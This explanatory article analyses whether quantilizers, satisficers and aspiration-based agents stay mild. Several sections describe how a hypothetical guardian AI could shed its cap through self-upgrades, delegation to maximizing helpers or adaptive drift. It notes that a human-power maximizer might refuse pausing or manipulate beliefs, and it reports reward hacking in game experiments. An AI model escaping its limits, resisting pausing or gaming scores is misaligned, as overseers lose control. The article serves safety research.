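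This covers any disaster that one decision can cause by itself, such as a raid that starts a war. It also covers part of the four-level example, where officials choose universal surveillance in one year out of 1,000 and the guardian chooses it in one year out of 100. Over a century, that averages 0.1 years of universal surveillance under the officials and one year under the guardian. If each of those years does the same harm whatever happens in the others, the guarantee works as intended.

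Taylor asked whether a weaker assumption than "costs add up" would still make separate choices safe. One candidate is that every harm comes from a few decisions acting together. If the decisions are otherwise independent and no harm needs more than two of them, the factor is at most (1/q)<sup>2</sup>, or 100 at q = 0.1, even over a thousand decisions. If some harms need three decisions, the limit rises to 1,000.

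A guardian's worst harms may take many more than three decisions. Travellers can drive around one checkpoint, but a thousand can block every route. Taylor's example was a trading program whose trades each look ordinary but together spell out the code of a dangerous AI, which another computer then runs. A guardian's ordinary steps could add up to harm without any hidden code, because the same kind of step scores better every time.

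Suppose the guardian separately considers twenty proposals, each to connect another set of records (phone calls, bank payments, train tickets) to a central system. Officials would approve each with a probability of one in ten. Every link makes a plot slightly easier to detect, so approval always scores higher than refusal. With q at 0.1, approval fills the entire top tenth, so the guardian approves all twenty. Officials would have approved two on average. An overseer who checked the decisions one at a time would find that each complied with the rule.

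Separate choices can also go wrong when earlier ones change the situation for later ones. Officials may send in armed police once in 1,000 decisions in a calm city and once in five during a riot. With q at 0.1, the guardian can send them in at most once in 100 decisions while the city is calm. If its own checkpoints cause a riot, it will send in the police every time, provided that option scores best. The guarantee is relative to officials already facing the riot, although officials in charge from the start might never have caused one.

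### Kosoy's sequential version

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, developed a form of quantilization for a whole course of action and completed one part of it in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018). The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a model in which the world is in one of a limited number of states and each action moves it to another state with known probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent's reference policy serves as the base distribution.

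Each state has a reward, which the agent knows, and a hidden penalty, which it doesn't. Both add up over time, and later moments count for less. The agent assumes the worst about the penalties, subject to one condition: the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. The worst case puts the whole penalty on whichever state the agent visits most disproportionately, compared with the reference policy. Kosoy proved that the agent should therefore choose the policy that maximizes:

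average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in any state to the reference policy's time there)

The number η sets how strongly the agent guards against hidden penalties, and the ratio takes the place of 1/q. Suppose officials spend 1% of the time in a lockdown and 0.1% in universal surveillance. One policy would raise lockdowns to 5% and leave surveillance unchanged, so its largest ratio is 5. Another would raise both to 2%, so its largest ratio is 20. With η at 1, the guardian would choose the second policy only if it earned at least 15 more units of reward.

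The resulting policy depends only on the current state and the time. If each moment counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random. Kosoy first showed that a computer can approximate the policy to any accuracy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kosoy then extended this result to the exact policy, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

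This version handles the linked records if the description of a state includes which links exist. Having all twenty links in place is then a state, and the guardian receives a large penalty for reaching it far more often than officials would. But twenty possible links make about a million states, and 300 make about 10<sup>90</sup>, so even a method that is fast relative to the number of states is far too slow. If the builders leave some links out to simplify the description, the penalty can't depend on those links.

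The method also assumes that the guardian knows how the world responds to every action. Kosoy deferred the cases where the agent must learn this or can see only part of the current state. A policy that would spend any time in a state the reference policy never reaches gets an infinitely bad score, which would rule out every truly new remedy.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt and colleagues, also gives a guarantee for sequences of decisions. It is as strong as the guarantee for a single choice if the agent can find a rewarding state and stay there. If the agent must keep travelling between rewarding states, it spends little time in any of them, and the guarantee becomes weak, though it still excludes the worst possible result. A guardian that moves from one emergency to the next is closer to the second case.

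### Quantilizing the whole plan

The direct remedy is to treat the guardian's future as one choice. The guardian would draw complete policies from a model of what officials would do over the whole period, rank them, and pick one at random from the best tenth. No sequence of actions could then be more than 10 times as likely as it is under the model, and the guarantee would cover harms that need twenty steps as well as those that need one.

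Quantilizing over a whole career, however, makes the guardian hardly more effective than the officials. Good and bad decisions average out over a long career, so the best tenth of careers aren't much better than a typical one. In a series of 100 of Taylor's number games, a player that quantilizes the whole series with q at 0.1 averages about 0.55 per game, compared with 0.5 for picking at random and 0.95 for quantilizing each game separately. Over 10,000 games, the average from quantilizing the whole series falls to about 0.505.

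The table compares this remedy with others for the twenty linked records. It assumes that officials decide on each link independently and that the guardian's score is the number of links.

| How the guardian chooses | Average number of links | Most that any sequence's probability can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates officials | 2 | 1 |
| Spreads an allowance of 10 evenly over all decisions (q ≈ 0.89) | 2.2 | 10 |
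| Uses the whole allowance on one decision | 2.9 | 10 |
| Quantilizes the whole plan (q = 0.1) | 4.6 | 10 |
| Quantilizes a new plan every four decisions (q = 0.1) | 7.8 | 100,000 |
| Quantilizes every decision (q = 0.1) | 20 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

Quantilizing the whole plan gets the most links of the methods with a factor of 10. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the guardian would need a model of how officials would respond to situations decades away.

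### A lifetime allowance

A guardian could instead make decisions one at a time and track how selective it has been. Each choice at level q uses log(1/q) of a fixed lifetime allowance, and once that runs out, the guardian may only imitate the officials. An allowance that lets probabilities rise by a factor of a million would allow six choices at q = 0.1, two at q = 0.001, or one at q = one in a million. The allowance limits how far the guardian's conduct can depart from that of the officials, but not how many robots or legal powers it may use.

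Privacy researchers have analysed a very similar running total. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to answers about a database that no answer reveals much about any one person. Each answer still leaks a little, and the leak is usually measured by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, as it is for a quantilizer. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) studied an analyst who chooses each question, and how much to leak, after seeing the earlier answers. They proved that adding up the leaks still gives a valid total. A "privacy filter" can therefore stop the questions before the total exceeds a fixed budget, even if nobody knows in advance how many there will be. A guardian needs the same flexibility because it can't know how many emergencies are coming.

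Privacy researchers also have a tighter way to add up leaks. When the leaks are small, positive and negative ones partly cancel, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, apart from a small chance of failure. Rogers and colleagues found that the standard formula for this total is no longer valid when the analyst chooses the size of each leak along the way, but they built a filter that comes within a constant factor of it. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later gave a filter that essentially matches the formula. This method wouldn't help a quantilizer. Apart from ties at the cut-off, every action it takes is exactly 1/q times as likely as before, so nothing cancels and the bound grows by the full factor of 1/q with each decision.

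The silent-teacher experiment also limited divergence over the agent's lifetime, but in a different way. Cohen and colleagues define the limit so that it holds whatever the agent observes, and point out that it applies to the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Because this is an average, an agent could stay close to its predictor in 99% of its possible lives and diverge by about 100 times the limit in the remaining 1%. A limit on every possible history, like the one a quantilizer would have, prevents this.

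In either form, an allowance leaves the guardian weakest after heavy use. After dealing with six crises at q = 0.1, a guardian would face the seventh with no more ability than the officials it imitates. Hostile groups could stage false alarms to use up the allowance, and a guardian that foresaw this might hold back during a real emergency.

### Starting afresh

The builders could renew the allowance every year. The guardian would then always have some ability to respond, but the factor of 10 would apply to each year separately, so a series of steps spread over five years could become 100,000 times as likely. The table makes this look safer than it is because it assumes that officials decide on each link independently. Officials who have approved ten links would probably approve the eleventh. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually approving all twenty, quantilizing the whole plan would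 raise it to at most 1 in 100, while five yearly allowances would give no protection.

The builders must also keep the base distribution fixed when they renew the allowance. In the four-level example, a guardian with q at 0.1 has a 1% chance of choosing universal surveillance in the first year. If the builders then use the guardian's own probabilities as each new year's base distribution, the chance rises to 10% in the second year and 100% in the third. A milder form of this could happen even if the builders make no mistake, as officials get used to what the guardian does and start to do the same.

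Renewal is less risky if people judge each year's plan by the state it leaves the world in, and the guardian has no goal beyond that judgement. In chess, such a machine would look a few moves ahead for a position that its user would consider good but could reach only with luck. It would repeat this throughout the game and play much better than its user, though worse than a machine that simply tried to win. It would have no reason to prepare a distant result that its user didn't want. However, it could still exploit its user's mistakes. People might approve of the state of the world at the end of each year's plan and misjudge where it leads.

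Evidence from each period could help set the limit for the next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but might not be safe. The user states an acceptable risk, such as a 5% chance of breaking a rule. Like a quantilizer, the method limits how many times more likely any action can be than under the safe policy, but it calculates this limit from records of the safe policy. If the new policy would take an action five times as often as the safe one, any harm from that action in the records counts five times. The method starts with a strict limit and loosens it for as long as the estimated risk, with a margin for error, stays acceptable.

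The guarantee extends to repeated rounds in which earlier choices affect later data. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because the system wasted fewer tests on molecules that nobody could make. For a guardian, though, the guarantee would cover only harm that appears in the records. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the world responds to a given action as it did before. That assumption would fail if a new technique made the virus easier to produce, and a limit based on data from the quiet years would no longer be reliable.

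It may be best to group only the decisions that could combine. A guardian could treat all surveillance decisions as one plan, with one allowance, and decide separately which vaccines to stockpile. It would then keep most of its usefulness on routine matters. But someone would have to know beforehand which ordinary decisions could add up to total control. A person who classifies a link between train tickets and medical records as public health may not recognize it as surveillance.

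## Do the caps survive if the guardian changes itself or builds successors?

A lifetime allowance restrains a guardian only while the guardian keeps counting what it has used, and a threshold works only while the guardian stops on reaching it. Over decades, a guardian would probably rewrite parts of its own software and build other machines to do some of its job, and either could remove the cap.

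The LessWrong entry *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would only rewrite itself or build successors in ways that preserve how it thinks in that respect. Its example is a paperclip maximizer, whose goal is stable because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Satisficing is not reflectively stable, because a satisficer may approve of a maximizer as well as another satisficer.

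The entry does count a satisficer as "reflectively consistent", a weaker property that only requires an agent to approve of successors like itself. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, a 2017 post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that satisficers lack even this property, because in some situations they would rather become maximizers. Sally's game show was one such situation, since becoming a maximizer raised her expected winnings to her target.

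Researchers say an agent "tiles" if it builds successors that choose as it does, and those build further successors of the same kind, like identical tiles on a floor. *Embedded Agency* argues that building such a successor is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals over time. To an agent that is part of the world, its future self is another part of the world that it can influence.

### Wanting, not caring and delegating

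A guardian might want to drop its cap, as Sally did.

A satisficing guardian might also be indifferent to keeping its cap and lose it by chance. Suppose engineers offer it two upgrades to its planning software, one that stops at the first good enough plan and one that searches for the best. Both meet the threshold, so the guardian tosses a coin. After ten such choices, the chance that it is still a satisficer is 1 in 1,024.

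The guardian might instead keep its own cap but build a helper without one, like the gene-screening system that ended up watching 8 billion people. A design that prevents one of these losses may still allow another.

### Delegation as a rare human act

MIRI argued in 2015 that quantilizers resist this kind of delegation. Building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize, because a quantilizer also considers how likely people are to do the same thing. If people would find it bizarre to hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will seldom do so, however well that option scores.

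How rarely the guardian delegates depends on q. Suppose 1 in 500 human plans hands the task to an unrestricted optimizer. With q at 0.02, any action can become up to 50 times as likely, so the guardian's chance of delegating is up to 10% per decision. The chance will probably be close to that limit, because an unrestricted optimizer would score very well on the stated goal. The table shows the upper limits for other shares, and how many independent decisions would make delegation more likely than not.

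| Share of human plans that delegate | Chance per decision, q = 0.1 | Decisions needed, q = 0.1 | Chance per decision, q = 0.02 | Decisions needed, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 347 | 1% | 69 |
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 35 | 10% | 7 |
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 4 | 100% | 1 |

The number of decisions matters because delegating once may be enough. An optimizer that controls the guardian's robots might never give them back.

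MIRI's argument depends on delegation being unusual, and it becomes less unusual as people hand more of their work to AI. If the share of plans that involve delegation rose from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, a guardian with q at 0.02 could go from a 10% chance of delegating to certainty, with no change to its code. The builders could freeze the base distribution at an earlier date, but it would then contain nothing about how officials handle newer threats.

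Most delegation to AI is much milder than this, such as an official asking a program to sort applications. But records of official decisions may not distinguish that from releasing an unrestricted optimizer. As with a closure order, the same instruction could also do far more harm if it came from a guardian, because a guardian can write much stronger software.

The builders could also assign a base probability of zero to every plan that creates an unrestricted optimizer. They would then have to recognise all such plans, including ones that create an optimizer as a side effect.

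### "No special reason"

*Embedded Agency* doubts that quantilizers tile, because a quantilizer has "no special reason" to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is compatible with MIRI's argument, in which all the protection comes from human habits. The quantilizer's own ranking favors loosening the rule, because a version of the guardian that selects more strongly will score better on every later decision.

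Human habits are also a poor defence against small changes. People seldom build maximizers, but they install software upgrades all the time. Suppose officials approve an upgrade in 1 of every 100 decisions, that the same kind of upgrade would halve the guardian's q, and that approving it always scores best. With q at 0.1, the guardian has a 10% chance of choosing the upgrade at each decision. The chance rises to 20% once q has fallen to 0.05, then to 40% and 80% after the next two halvings. On average, it takes about 19 decisions for q to fall from 0.1 to 0.00625. From then on, the guardian halves q at every decision, and after ten more decisions q is about 6 in a million, even though no single upgrade was unusual by human standards.

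*Embedded Agency* compares the amount of selection to a knob. Turning it up seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A guardian that changes itself or builds successors controls the amount of selection itself.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, is more hopeful. It argues that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to turn itself into a maximizer or build a stronger optimizer. But the entry describes a different kind of quantilizer, which limits outcomes instead of actions. This agent considers the range of outcomes that could follow if it did nothing, and aims for a random one from, say, the best 1%. It behaves like a maximizer guarding against an adversary who can make any outcome terrible, as long as doing nothing remains fairly safe on average, so it avoids making any one outcome too likely.

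This gives the agent a reason to keep its cap. Suppose universal surveillance has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising without the guardian. With q at 0.01, the guardian may raise that chance to at most 1 in 1,000. This limit applies whether the guardian or a helper sets up the cameras, so it rules out any helper that would make universal surveillance certain.

The same limit applies to good outcomes, as Arbital points out. If humanity had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving a very dangerous century unaided, this guardian could raise that chance to at most 10%. The guardian would also have to predict everything its helpers might do, including helpers more intelligent than itself.

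### Trusting a smarter successor

A guardian that wants to keep its cap still has to work out whether a successor will keep it. The successor is meant to be better at planning, so the guardian can't check it by predicting each of its actions. *Embedded Agency* calls the ability to trust such a successor anyway "Vingean reflection" and describes two ways to get it wrong.

One difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system can't show in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it would be able to prove anything, including falsehoods. A guardian that reasons by proof therefore can't accept a successor just because the successor takes only actions it has proved safe.

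The other mistake is to trust the successor without any such grounds, which leads to procrastination. A guardian that is sure its future self will inspect a suspicious laboratory can leave the inspection until tomorrow. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever inspects the laboratory.

The positive results so far cover only limited decision rules, such as satisficing with a threshold. They show how a satisficer might trust its successors, but don't give it a reason to reject a maximizer as a successor. *Embedded Agency* calls for results about more useful rules, under weaker assumptions.

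### A floor and a ceiling

One way to keep an agent from becoming a maximizer is to count too much expected utility as failure. Armstrong's 2017 post describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. It generally won't turn into a maximizer of that utility, which would exceed the upper bound, or a minimizer, which would fall below the lower one.

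In one of Armstrong's cases, the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1, choose one, and receive that number as its utility. If its expected utility must be very close to 1/2, it can choose at random, but it can't always take the larger number, because that would average 2/3 and exceed the upper bound. If the builders instead set the range very close to 2/3, the agent must take the larger number. The upper bound prevents maximizing only if it is below what a maximizer would achieve.

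The ceiling also applies to an average, so a guardian can satisfy it and still be very likely to build a maximizer. Suppose the guardian must keep the expected yearly risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. Building a maximizing helper would reduce the risk to 1 in a million, which is too low, while doing nothing would leave it at 1 in 100, which is too high. But if the guardian builds the helper with a probability of 92.5% and otherwise does nothing, the expected risk is about 0.75 in 1,000, which meets both bounds.

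Armstrong doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He says that his agent won't become a maximizer, "at least not directly", and that the design isn't directly useful for anything. If the agent has no uncertainty, it can turn itself into a maximizer of a different function, which equals 1 inside the range and 0 outside it.

Armstrong had sketched another satisficer in 2015 that "would not effectively aid" a maximizer of its own utility function. This addresses the problem of uncapped helpers much more directly. But by design, it also would not effectively resist an agent that minimizes its utility. For a guardian, that agent could be an AI trying to cause a pandemic, the sort of opponent the guardian exists to stop.

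### Agents that aim for a target

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig and based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents without a "more is better" objective. Like Dima and colleagues' fruit buyer, its agents aim for an acceptable range or value, called an aspiration. For example, an AI managing the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

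*Aspiration-based designs 2*, a post from the project, explains the basic algorithm using the example of a household robot that should bring home 2.5 apples on average. The robot can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two packs. Public transport gets it there before closing time two times in three.

The robot first works out the range of averages each option allows. Walking allows 3 to 6 apples, public transport 2 to 4, and staying at home 0. It then chooses an option whose range includes the target, or randomizes between one that overshoots and one that undershoots. It could take public transport, or it could walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6 and otherwise stay at home.

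After each step, the robot updates its target. If it takes public transport and arrives in time, it aims for 3.75 apples, to make up for the trips that would have failed. It reaches this average by buying one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Over all trips, the average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

The post proves that the algorithm meets the target on average if the target is feasible, the robot's model of the world is correct, and the robot never returns to an earlier state.

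A much cruder method has the same guarantee. The agent could decide at random at the start whether to maximize or minimize throughout, with the odds set to produce the right average. The post warns that a climate AI using this method might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The full algorithm can avoid extreme actions, but the guarantee about the average doesn't require it to.

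Dima and colleagues' multi-measure version can also limit the probability of particular events. A guardian's builders could require it to keep the chance of a pandemic below 1 in 1,000 and the chance of an uncapped AI existing at the end of the year below 1 in a million. The second limit would cover helpers as well as the guardian, if the builders could define "uncapped AI" and the guardian could recognise one.

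The algorithm also narrows the acceptable range as it runs, so an agent that starts out as a satisficer, with a lower limit and no effective upper one, may later have an upper limit below the maximum. Dima and colleagues conclude that it avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does. They also mention agents arranged in levels, where the top level sets aspirations for the levels below. A guardian built this way could tell its gene-screening system to stop between 99% and 99.5% of dangerous orders while checking no more than 1% of customers, rather than to stop as many as possible.

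None of this shows that an aspiration-based guardian would stay aspiration-based. *Aspiration-based designs 1*, the project's 2024 introduction, assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and that the agent is entirely separate from its environment. The agent therefore has no action that changes its own rule. In a footnote, the introduction acknowledges that the agent might cause others to maximize something, but leaves a rule against this outside the project's scope.

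The basic aspiration-based algorithm finds the range for each option by computing both the plan that would maximize the total and the plan that would minimize it. A guardian using it would therefore already have a maximizing plan in memory, and a small change to its code could make it carry out that plan.

### Softly maximizing human power

Heitzig's newest work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), takes a different approach. It describes an AI that tries to preserve people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham measure each person's power in bits. Someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has three bits, since 2<sup>3</sup> is 8. With their suggested settings, a goal that the person would reach half the time counts as a quarter of a goal. The total gives extra weight to the people with the least power,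 and adding one all-powerful person wouldn't raise it.

The AI maximizes this total "softly", meaning it chooses at random but favours actions that leave people with more power. In a simple case with no uncertainty, an action that adds one bit to the long-term total becomes 2<sup>β</sup> times as likely, where β sets how strongly the AI favours such actions. The action becomes twice as likely when β is 1 and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10.

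Heitzig and Potham prove that their requirements lead to particular formulas for power. They then argue from simplified situations that an AI with this objective would have reasons to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. It should also object to universal surveillance if surveillance reduces what people can do. This differs considerably from SatisfIA's original working hypothesis that no AI should be allowed to maximize any function of the state of the world.

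An earlier related paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a small experiment in a gridworld, a simple simulated world. It also lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. These would happen only when they increased the measured total of human power, so the paper leaves open whether they are undesirable. For a guardian, refusing to be paused would be a serious problem, because overseers might need to pause it precisely when they disagree with its measurements.

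The goal of preserving human power might well be reflectively stable, for the same reason as the goal of making paperclips, but the softness of the maximizing probably wouldn't be. An AI that raised its own β would choose the best actions more often and could expect a higher total, so a soft maximizer is more likely to raise β than to leave it alone. The AI might still value human power as much as ever, but it would maximize harder, and any flaw in its measure of human power would then do more damage.

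### Forbidding self-change

A ban on self-modification would have to block more than the command that edits the guardian's code. In 2011, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* allowed that a ban might work if it covered "any variant of this technique", and there are many variants. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider agents that are part of the world and have versatile tools, such as arms and fingers. A guardian with robots could reach the computers it runs on, or persuade an engineer to change the code.

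More importantly, the guardian could leave its own code alone and build a separate machine with no cap. Giving that machine its sensors and robots would have the same effect as rewriting itself. So a ban on changing its own code adds little protection against a guardian that tries to escape its cap, as long as it is allowed to build any helpers it chooses.

Such a ban is still useful against accidents. A guardian that can't upgrade itself won't lose its cap by choosing at random between two versions of its planning software, or halve its q with each upgrade. A new machine also needs chips and electricity, which overseers can see more easily than a few changed lines of code.

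Under the ban, people would have to find and repair every fault in the guardian themselves. The ban might also make some designs avoid information. Suppose Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer needs an average of 1/2 and must choose between two numbers it hasn't seen. If it can commit in advance to choosing at random, it loses nothing by looking at them first. If it can't, and the numbers are 0.8 and 0.9, neither choice is in its range. Armstrong notes that an agent unable to modify itself may therefore prefer not to know the numbers.

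Extending the ban to all helpers would make a guardian nearly useless, and its builders would again have to decide what counts as a helper. Arbital points out that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a set temperature. To be sure that a satisficer stays mild, its builders might have to stop it from making anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. A guardian couldn't screen the world's gene orders under that rule.

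Arbital suggests that building a helper as mild as the agent could count as mild, but building a strong optimizer shouldn't, even if it takes little effort. No known rule for choosing actions makes that distinction reliably. Arbital's entry on "other-izing" lists it as an open problem to find a workable alternative to maximizing and satisficing that is at least reflectively consistent, and preferably reflectively stable.

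Even mild helpers can weaken a quantilizer's guarantee, because the factors by which each can raise the probability of a choice multiply along a chain of helpers, just as they do over successive decisions. If a guardian, its helper and the helper's own helper each choose with q at 0.1, a particular combination of their choices can become 1,000 times as likely. They would all have to share one limit on the total increase, and someone outside the group would have to track how much of it they had used.

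## What have experiments with real AI systems shown?

No guardian AI exists, so nobody has tested whether a threshold or a quantilizer would restrain one. Researchers have tested the narrower questions of what happens when a program selects strongly for a score that is only roughly right, and whether selecting less strongly helps. Their programs moved around small grids, played video games and answered maths questions. The results are evidence about harms that the score leaves out. They don't show whether a limit would last, because none of the programs could rewrite itself or build helpers.

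### A grid with one false reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring tile or stays put. One, two or four of the tiles are goals, which give a reward of 0.9 per step, and ordinary tiles give 0.1. One corrupt tile gives a true reward of 0, but the agent observes a reward of 1 there, as if its reward sensor had short-circuited.

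The quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every tile. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a cut-off, goes there and stays. Everitt and colleagues compared it with two ordinary learning agents. Q-learning estimates the value of each move and takes the one with the highest estimate, except for one move in ten, which it picks at random. Softmax chooses at random but favours moves with higher estimated values. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step.

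| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, cut-off 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, cut-off 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, cut-off 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the false reward and stayed with it, observing a reward of about 0.92 per step while earning almost no true reward. Softmax did little better, so randomness alone isn't enough. Softmax randomizes over moves, and many different moves can lead back to the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent instead randomizes over destinations, so the corrupt tile counts once however many routes lead to it. Similarly, the guardian with 1,111 plans could either pick from all its plans or first treat each level of control as a single option.

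The runs behind these averages differ widely, because each run of the quantilizing agent tends to settle either on a goal or on the corrupt tile. If the agent picked evenly among these tiles, it would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures, but the results for one goal are lower, and much lower at the two higher cut-offs. All three cut-offs should select the same tiles, since no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so the shortfall probably comes from how the agent explored or learned and not from the rule itself.

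This agent is also closer to a satisficer that picks at random from all good-enough options than to Taylor's quantilizer, because it has no human behaviour to sample from. According to the accompanying theorem, such an agent loses at most about 6% of the possible reward if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state.

### Carey's three games

Carey's 2019 experiments added human behaviour and used three video games in which the agent's score differs from what the designer wants.

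| Game | Score the agent receives | What the designer wants | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Travel far without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points won without a bumper trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

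Human players had made 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Each imitator was a neural network trained to copy all the recordings for one game. Each quantilizer was a network trained to copy only the best-scoring fraction q of them, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. The maximizers were standard reinforcement learning agents.

All the maximizers got high scores but did badly at what the designer wanted, and the quantilizers beat them in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

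The Hopper result shows that a bad target can still be useful. Forward lean is a terrible thing to maximize, but in the human recordings, attempts with more lean also tended to go better, so copying the top 1% by lean meant copying better players.

The theory predicted that quantilization would do best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies, because the hidden part of its score can only be a penalty. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of human behaviour and that its network copies that sample imperfectly. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1% of the recordings comes to about 38 attempts at Hopper, nine at Mountain Car and four at pinball. A guardian's builders would face the same problem, because a small q would discard nearly all of their already scarce records.

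### Best-of-N sampling

AI developers already use a method closely related to quantilization, called best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it, and notes that developers also use it while training frontier models.

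The quantilizer's limit also applies to best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q. The system can return an answer only if the model wrote it in one of the N tries. If the model writes a particular answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N tries is at most N × p. So no answer becomes more than N times as likely as in a single try, and if hidden costs are never negative, the expected hidden cost is at most N times that of a single try. The same limit applies to any rule for choosing one of N independent draws.

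Best-of-N and quantilization spread their selection differently. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the fact that best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × u<sup>N−1</sup>, where u is the share of the model's answers that score lower. With N at 10, the very best answers become 10 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about one fiftieth as likely. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would never return the median answer.

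In the four-level pandemic example, suppose a guardian drew ten plans from its model of officials and took the best. It would choose universal surveillance about 1% of the time, the same as a quantilizer with q at 0.1. But in 35% of cases all ten plans would be level 1, so the guardian would stay at level 1. Expected deaths would be about 3.2 million a year, compared with 727,000 for the quantilizer. This agrees with Taylor's proof that no rule with the same limit scores higher than a quantilizer.

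### When more answers make things worse

A higher-scoring answer can be worse. Suppose an answer's true quality, from 0 to 1, equals the share of answers it outscores, except that the top 5% are worthless because their high scores come from errors in the reward model. The table uses invented numbers to show the average true quality of the chosen answer.

| N, or 1/q | Best-of-N | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
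| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both methods improve at first and then get worse as selection gets stronger. The quantilizer does better than best-of-N under mild selection. Under strong selection it does worse, because once q falls to 0.05 it takes every answer from the worthless group. Best-of-N declines more gradually because it sometimes draws none of the worthless answers.

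Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection grows stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. They compare the rise and fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They then added a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and the penalty grew with that network's error on a new answer. The table shows accuracy at the best N they tried and then at N = 512.

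| Test | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Choosing from 512 answers with the reward model alone gave very poor results on the reasoning tasks. The penalty helped on all three tests, although the network that computes it was trained only on GSM8K questions. In two of the tests, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical answer. This may only mean that the reward model was inaccurate on those questions. A penalty on unusual plans would discourage a guardian from taking bizarre measures, but it would also count against a good response to a new kind of threat.

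Huang and colleagues estimated the turning point. As N grows, the loss from having no good answer shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the possible loss from being misled grows in proportion to the reward model's typical error times the square root of N. Ignoring some smaller factors, the N that balances the two losses is proportional to (1/typical error)^(2/3). Cutting the typical error a thousandfold would therefore justify drawing only about a hundred times as many answers.

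### Softer ways to select

In best-of-N, drawing more answers also means selecting more strongly. A quantilizer sets the strength of selection separately, through q. With q at 0.1, the limit on that strength is about 10 whether the quantilizer draws 1,000 answers or 10,000.

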